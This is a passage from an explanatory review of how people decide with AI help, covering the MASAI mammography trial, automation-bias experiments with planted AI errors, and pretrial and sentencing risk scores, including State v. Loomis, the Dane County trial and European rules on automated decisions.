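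Double reading takes a lot of work, and many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than single reading.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

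In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram and what they saw.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Information from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10, highest 1% of all cases | Two | The same, plus an "extra high risk" flag |

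The AI scored each marked area from 1 to 98 for how suspicious it looked. Radiologists had to read the mammogram without the marks first and turn them on at the end. But they could see the overall risk score from the start, so the design delayed only part of the AI's influence.

The risk score is more like a confidence level than a predicted label, because it comes without a recommendation on whether to recall the woman. The flag on the highest 1% came closer to a label, since radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The marks are a simple kind of explanation that a radiologist can check by looking at the marked area. Radiologists made the final decision in every case.

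Lång and colleagues intended the scores to prime the radiologists, writing that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when told that a case was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when told that it was high-risk. Designers more often treat priming as a drawback.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening.

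| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

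AI support cut the reading workload by 44.2%. Each mammogram received about 1.15 readings on average, including those at consensus meetings, compared with 2.07 under standard double reading. Lång and colleagues estimated that the saving for the first 80,000 women would equal 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. This matters because AI support had removed the second reader from most cases, which could have led to more missed cancers.

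Sensitivity did rise significantly (p = 0.031). It is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The interval cancer rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, which gives sensitivities of 338/420 and 262/355. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, because a cancer found at screening counts towards sensitivity even if it would not have appeared before the next screening.

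Radiologists would probably have found many of the additional cancers at a later screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Earlier detection may allow milder treatment for the first kind, but detecting the second kind is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three of the least aggressive early cancers in the milk ducts. These are good signs, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

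### Which part of the design helped

In MASAI's AI group, radiologists saw risk scores and marks, most mammograms had one reader instead of two, and the highest-risk cases came with an instruction. No group received only one of these changes, so the trial can't show which of them produced the gain. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't establish complementary performance.

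The radiologists knew whether they were reading with AI support, which may have affected how carefully they read. They worked at a single centre with a low recall rate, and most were highly experienced. Less experienced readers might dismiss fewer of the AI's false alarms.

Other trials have used AI differently. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single reading in which detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. In ScreenTrustCAD, the detection rate was 1.04 times that of standard double reading when AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and 0.98 times when AI worked alone. The review combines the results of these two trials and MASAI but advises against using the combined figure because the trials addressed different questions.

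ScreenTrustCAD also preserved more independent judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's radiologists did not see the AI's results when they first read a mammogram. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection rose more in MASAI partly because radiologists saw the AI's results while reading. That would be a reason to show radiologists the results as they read, but the trials also used different software, which could explain the difference.

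### How far radiologists followed the AI

The trial can't show how often radiologists overrode the AI. Most mammograms had no recommendation to override, and measuring the influence of the marks would require each radiologist's decision before and after turning them on.

The cases with the "extra high risk" flag come closest to testing whether radiologists overrule the AI. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 490 had this flag. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. They therefore rejected the flag in 61% of cases, although they had been told to make exceptions only for obvious false alarms.

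If radiologists had recalled all 490 women, total recalls in the AI group would have been 35% higher. Most of the additional women would probably have been healthy, though some may have had cancers that appeared later. Radiologists kept substantial influence where the pressure to follow the AI was strongest, and they used that influence to prevent many false alarms.

Radiologists' influence is much harder to see in low-risk cases. They found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. If they had cleared all these cases without looking, the overall results would hardly have changed. So for three-quarters of the AI group, the detection rate can't show whether radiologists read the scans carefully or simply accepted the AI's score.

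Lång and colleagues infer that the scores and marks did not cause harmful over-reliance, because the false alarm rate did not rise. But a radiologist who trusts a low score too much can also miss a cancer, which would not raise that rate. The interval cancer rate is better evidence, but it shows only the net effect. The AI could have helped radiologists find cancers it marked while making them miss others it didn't.

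Radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, compared with 40 found without AI support. This was the main exception to the general increase in detection. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not find lower AI scores for these cancers.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see how they affect radiologists' judgments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

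| Radiologist's experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On a set of 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, these rates would give overall accuracies of about 62%, 64% and 71%. Copying every suggestion would give 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did at least that well, and even they misclassified more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

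The danger in ordinary practice is smaller than these figures suggest. Sánchez points out that the AI made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The table also compares different mammograms, so it doesn't show how accurately the radiologists would have rated the same images without AI help.

Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

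Doctors can change an answer after seeing AI output and still make the decision themselves, if the output led them to look again and see something new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists said they sometimes revised their ratings because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. About as often, they did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

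People can also over-rely on other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. In Skåne, the second radiologist sees the first one's decision, so over-reliance would remain a problem even without the AI.

### Explanations and a biased model

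*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad AI advice. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

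Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI and six with it. For three of the six, a reasonably accurate model made the predictions, and for the other three, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

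| Help | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave about a third of the harm.

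This test was fairly favorable to explanations, because the heatmaps showed what was wrong with the model. The University of Michigan published an example in which the model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

Part of the difficulty may be that the clinicians did not know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased for or against particular groups of patients. A clinician who didn't expect the model to use age as a shortcut would learn little from a heatmap that highlighted the ribs.

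Even if clinicians had noticed the flaw, they would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves, because a misplaced heatmap, like a broken path in a maze, doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The heatmap offers little help with the diagnosis, unlike the marks in MASAI.

In other medical imaging, showing an explanation with the AI's prediction has not clearly worked better than showing the prediction alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last increase was not significant.

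Written advice from language models brings similar risks. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training about AI. Half received ordinary suggestions from a language model, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The training didn't prevent this harm, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because every participant had been trained.

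Physicians may also fail to benefit from good written advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a doctor can quickly inspect a mark on an image. The trial did not test this explanation, and the physicians may instead have written poor prompts or ignored correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

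### When the AI misses a cancer

If an AI fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist has no mark to check. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

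The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often, down from 0.47 to 0.44 times per second.

False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. When the AI marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without AI. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had already worried them. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had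 marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it.

The experiment was small, and every reader used AI in the second round, so a general change between the rounds might have contributed to the results. Readers who had become less willing to recall anyone would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found in both sets of cases. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports more encouraging results from an earlier eye-tracking study, in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

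The result on missed cancers is more worrying for MASAI than the result on false marks. Radiologists readily rejected the AI's strongest warnings, but when the score was low, only one radiologist read the image, and the score suggested to them that cancer was unlikely. This may have done less harm because radiologists had to read the image before turning on any marks, and because the AI gave low scores to few of the cancers that radiologists found. Of the first 244 such cancers in the AI group, 208 had a score of 10.

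### Skill after regular use of AI

Radiologists can correct an AI only if they can still read mammograms well without it. Sánchez's search, last updated in August 2026, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after regular use of AI. That study was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

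Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to detect growths in the colon. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.0089), and the detection rate was still associated with AI's introduction after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

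The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. Sánchez objects that the patients may have differed between the two periods, and that the season or some other trend may have affected the results. Doctors may also have preferred to use AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, in which case they would find fewer in the patients they examined without AI, even if their skill hadn't declined. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

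Even if the effect is real, average care could still improve. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.8 and 14.4 percentage points. If detection rose by 8.8 points with AI and fell by six points without it, average detection would still rise if doctors used AI in more than about 41% of colonoscopies. But patients examined without AI would be worse off, and doctors would be less able to notice what the AI had missed.

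MASAI allows an indirect check, because the same radiologists kept reading mammograms both with and without AI. Subtracting the results for the first 80,000 women from the final totals gives the detection rates for roughly the last 26,000.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | First 80,000 women | Remaining women |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Standard double reading | 5.1 | 4.6 |

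Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection with AI may have improved as radiologists got used to it and came to trust it more. But the recall rate for flagged cases shows little sign of growing trust. Radiologists recalled 38.6% of flagged cases in the first part of the trial and, by the same subtraction, about 40% in the rest.

A loss of skill could explain the lower detection rate without AI, and it would also make AI support look better by comparison. However, both changes in the detection rate are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers may have updated the earlier counts. The radiologists also had regular practice without AI, because die rolls assigned about half their sessions to standard reading. Radiologists would not get that practice in a programme that used AI for every mammogram.

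## Judges and risk scores: decisions the law reserves for people

It is much harder to tell whether a risk score improves judges' decisions, or whether judges are right to disagree with it, than to evaluate AI help in radiology. A radiologist who recalls a woman for tests usually learns whether she has cancer, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns what that person would have done if released. Many legal systems also require a person to make the decision, however accurate the score is.

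### From a criminal record to a recommendation

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and criminal history, but not their race or gender. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

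A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to be released. This formula reflects local policies and resources, so whoever designed it had already judged how much risk justifies bail before any defendant appeared in court.

The judge receives the scores, the nine facts and the recommendation together, which amounts to a predicted label with an explanation. The judge can check the facts against the case file.

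### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bail decision is correct if it gives cash bail to people who would be rearrested under a signature bond, and signature bonds to everyone else. The court can then check only its decisions to give signature bonds.

| Decision | Would not be rearrested under a signature bond | Would be rearrested under a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Correct, and visible | Wrong, and visible |
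| Cash bail | Wrong, but nobody sees it | Correct, but nobody sees it |

No one can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can make a judge look better than they are, because jailing someone wrongly leaves no evidence of the mistake, unlike a wrongful release, which may cause a scandal.

Even this definition of a correct decision is questionable. A risk score predicts what will happen without bail, but Imai and colleagues point out that a judge also needs to know whether bail would change that outcome. Two defendants might have the same score of 30% for risk of rearrest. If bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 5% and leave the second's unchanged, the case for bail is much stronger for the first. For some people, bail might increase the risk.

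Judges also weigh things that no prediction covers, such as the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted or, at sentencing, how much blame the offender deserves. A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore have predicted badly, or predicted well but given more weight to something else.

### What a score may decide: *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on this question is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had received the maximum sentence on two charges related to a drive-by shooting. As Cane explains in the case brief *State v. Loomis*, the sentencing judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in the report that judges read before sentencing. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the tool took gender into account and because its maker kept the method secret,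 so he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

The court upheld the sentence. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, allows judges to consider a score within limits. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may use it to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, or to set the conditions of supervision. Reports containing a score must warn judges about the tool's secret method, its reliance on data about groups, and concerns that it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

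The court accepted that the score had not determined the sentence, because the sentencing judge had cited other factors. But nobody can observe what a judge who has seen a score would have decided without it. Slobogin, a law professor, objects in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will in practice make prison more likely, all else being equal.

In a Dane County bail hearing described in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond for a man accused of assault who had missed a court date. The official called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. *Loomis* concerns sentencing, so it did not govern this hearing, but a score can decide any close case in the same way. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes the decision,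 and in those cases it determines the result.

The ruling makes more sense if it is read as requiring judges to be able to justify the sentence without the score. Judges can meet that requirement and still be influenced by the score, because the other factors in a case often support a range of sentences.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers can measure a score's influence by withholding it at random in some cases. Dane County did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 at first hearings, where officials called commissioners decide on bail. The commissioners saw the PSA in half of the cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first field experiment of its kind.

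*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when the commissioner did not see it.

| Commissioner's decision and PSA's recommendation | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond, against the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
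| Cash bail, against the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% when they saw it. Most of this agreement would have happened anyway. Here the simple model of handing over decisions needs no assumption about coincidental agreement, because the trial measured it:

share handed over = (0.755 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699) ≈ 19%

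The true figure could plausibly range from about 6% to 32%. Still, the commissioners clearly kept most of their influence. They imposed cash bail about as often with the PSA as without it (25.6% against 25.2%), while the PSA recommended it in about 36% of cases. Seeing the recommendations seems to have changed who got cash bail rather than how many people did.

Random assignment also makes it possible to compare errors that nobody sees. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would not be rearrested under a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is a visible correct decision, or cash bail, which is an invisible mistake. Any fall in the first number must therefore mean an equal rise in the second:

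change in unnecessary cash bail = correct signature bonds without the PSA − correct signature bonds with it

If commissioners made 560 correct signature-bond decisions per thousand cases without the PSA and 540 with it, they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 20 more people with the PSA. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total for either group. The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the bail decision.

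The recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had some influence on commissioners' decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions when commissioners saw the PSA.

The PSA never made decisions alone in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how well it would have performed. Within that range, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the commissioners. Its total error rate was also significantly higher than theirs for non-white arrestees, but the evidence was less clear for all arrestees together. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and it was also harsher than the commissioners.

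Which decision-maker is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crime, the commissioners were clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a rearrest. For violent crime, this threshold was 0.35 in the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly preferable at any value.

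### Why better predictions might not have helped

Those results use interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), also found modest changes in decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when commissioners saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. But overall, the PSA group and the other group did not differ significantly in the share of people arrested for a new crime (28% and 27%), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

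Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court did not miss it much more often than people with low scores. The researchers also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, judges could have prevented little crime through their bail decisions, even with perfect predictions of risk.

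Imai and colleagues report a trial of the same tool in Utah, analyzing 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from the case file without a hearing. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than it. In 52.7% of cases without the PSA, judges required cash bail although the tool would have recommended release without it. The share fell to 46.1% when judges saw the recommendation. Whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against the harm of crime, and Imai and colleagues show that the preferred system changes with that weighting.

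### Good reasons and bad reasons to depart from a score

Virginia gives some judges a risk score when they sentence people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentencing changed after the state introduced the scores. Judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

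In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac report that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending.

Judges may be lenient with young defendants because courts have long considered young people less to blame and treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Youth also predicts reoffending, so it raises the risk score while lowering the deserved punishment. A researcher who counts only reoffending would classify the judge's leniency as under-reliance on the score, but the judge may have believed the prediction and still decided that a lighter sentence was right. In such cases, a judge who followed the score more closely would give up control over a question of values as well as a prediction.

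Other departures from the score are harder to defend. The abstract for a talk by Stevenson (HDSI, 2021) reports racial disparities in Virginia's scores and in how judges applied them. A judge can treat defendants unequally by following the score for some and making exceptions for others, even if each decision seems reasonable on its own.

The strongest evidence against discretion comes from bail decisions in a large American city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Virginia's judges can argue that they also weighed how much punishment a person deserves. That defence is weaker for bail, because the law usually directs judges to consider the risk of missed court dates and new crime instead.

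The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. The right to override the algorithm therefore helped a few judges make better decisions, though most used it badly. In Dane County, by contrast, commissioners did at least as well as the PSA, so neither result shows how judges compare with algorithms in general.

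Pretrial officers, like judges, override risk scores, and *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes the personal, professional and organisational pressures that lead them to do so. Even a judge who considers a recommendation carefully may not know how much discretion an officer has already used.

### Scores, race and the weight people give to risk

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how laypeople use risk scores. Crowdworkers read descriptions of defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial, some with a risk score and some without. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging both the score's accuracy and their own. The score also led people to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

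An audit of the score alone would miss this problem. A tool might make equally good predictions for both groups and still increase inequality if people accept its high scores more readily for one group. The participants were not judges, though, and their answers affected nobody's freedom. The Dane County trial, which involved real decisions, found no significant effect on racial fairness.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and a co-author, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 laypeople made decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score made them respond more strongly to increases in risk when deciding whom to detain. A score can thus influence how people weigh risk against other values, even if it includes no guidance on how to do so.

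Recommendations can also affect decisions separately from the predictions behind them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright found that recommendations of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. This resembles the hotel-review result, where showing a label changed decisions more than showing highlighted words did.

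### What European law requires

European rules are meant to secure human involvement in advance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not cover police and criminal courts when they fight crime, but a separate directive has a similar rule for them.

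Because of the word "solely", a company might get around the right by having an employee approve every automated result. Guidance from European data protection authorities therefore requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

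Under the SCHUFA judgment, influence matters as well as formal authority, so Article 22 still applies when a bank employee could approve a loan but almost never does so after a low score. The court did not specify how much influence is too much. In Dane County, commissioners who saw a recommendation of cash bail followed it in about 52% of cases, and they would have imposed cash bail in many of these anyway. The score had much less influence there than in SCHUFA, so the same reasoning would probably not treat it as the decision.

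The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. These systems include some that assess a person's risk of reoffending and some that help judges apply the law to facts. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

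These duties do not yet apply to the systems on that list. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Even then, Article 14 will not require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. A company could explain the system's limits, warn about automation bias and provide a button for rejecting the output, and users might still accept most wrong recommendations. Doctors trained about AI were still misled by errors planted in a language model's output.

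### Responsibility without influence

Critics argue that such rules can leave officials worse off if they lack the time or information to disagree with a machine. These officials approve nearly everything and take the blame for any harm, while the people who built the system or chose its thresholds avoid it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an official a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The public may also accept a poor system more readily because a person appears to supervise it.

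Commissioners in Dane County rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, and judges in Utah and Virginia also departed from theirs, so the court studies do not support the claim that officials approve nearly everything. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms that commissioners do not have to follow the PSA. Judges have legal training, secure authority and, in many courts, a duty to give reasons. A clerk with a queue of benefit claims may have none of these, so the claim could be true of many offices but not of courts.

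The claim about blame is also uncertain, because following a recommendation can protect a person from blame. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that recommendations make mistakes less damaging for judges, who can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct changed little. These judges seem to have considered overriding a recommendation riskier than following it.

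Officials who are able to disagree with the machine may still follow it because they alone would have to explain an override that went wrong. Judges may be especially reluctant to override a recommendation to detain, since nobody sees the mistake of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Accountability can therefore weaken independent judgement, even though it is one of the main reasons for keeping a person in the decision.

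Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are correctable faults in how institutions assign blame. Institutions could hold the people who choose a tool and its thresholds responsible for its typical errors, and hold judges responsible only for what they could reasonably have noticed. The *SCHUFA* ruling is a step toward this because it places duties on the company that produces the score. A judge's written reasons also give a defendant something to appeal against, even if the judge rarely departs from the score. However, *Loomis* shows how little written reasons can reveal about a score's influence.

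Courts could get better evidence by continuing to withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. They would then know how often the score changes decisions and whether it makes errors more or less common. Some defendants would go before a judge without a score that might have helped them, but this is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the score improves decisions.

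## What pooled experiments show about people working with AI

Hotel reviews, mammograms and bail decisions differ in so many ways that no single experiment can show what usually happens when people decide with AI help. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put different measures on one scale, it uses a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by how widely individual results vary:

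effect size = (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These effects are measured in standard deviations, not percentage points. An effect of 0.5 is a gain of five points if participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only two points if the standard deviation is 4.

### Better than people, worse than the better party

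Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effects from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so there were two comparisons to make:

gain over people alone = result together − people's result alone

gain over the better party = result together − the better of the two results alone

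On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Both differences are statistically significant. Both also appeared with the hotel reviews, where people who saw the label and heatmap were right 72.5% of the time, 21.4 points above people without help and 14.5 points below the AI alone.

Of 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone (complementary performance). Some of these gains will be due to chance. The average effect was negative, but the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

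People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone when they had to choose between options or estimate a number (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (0.19). This second average is based on 34 effects and isn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant.

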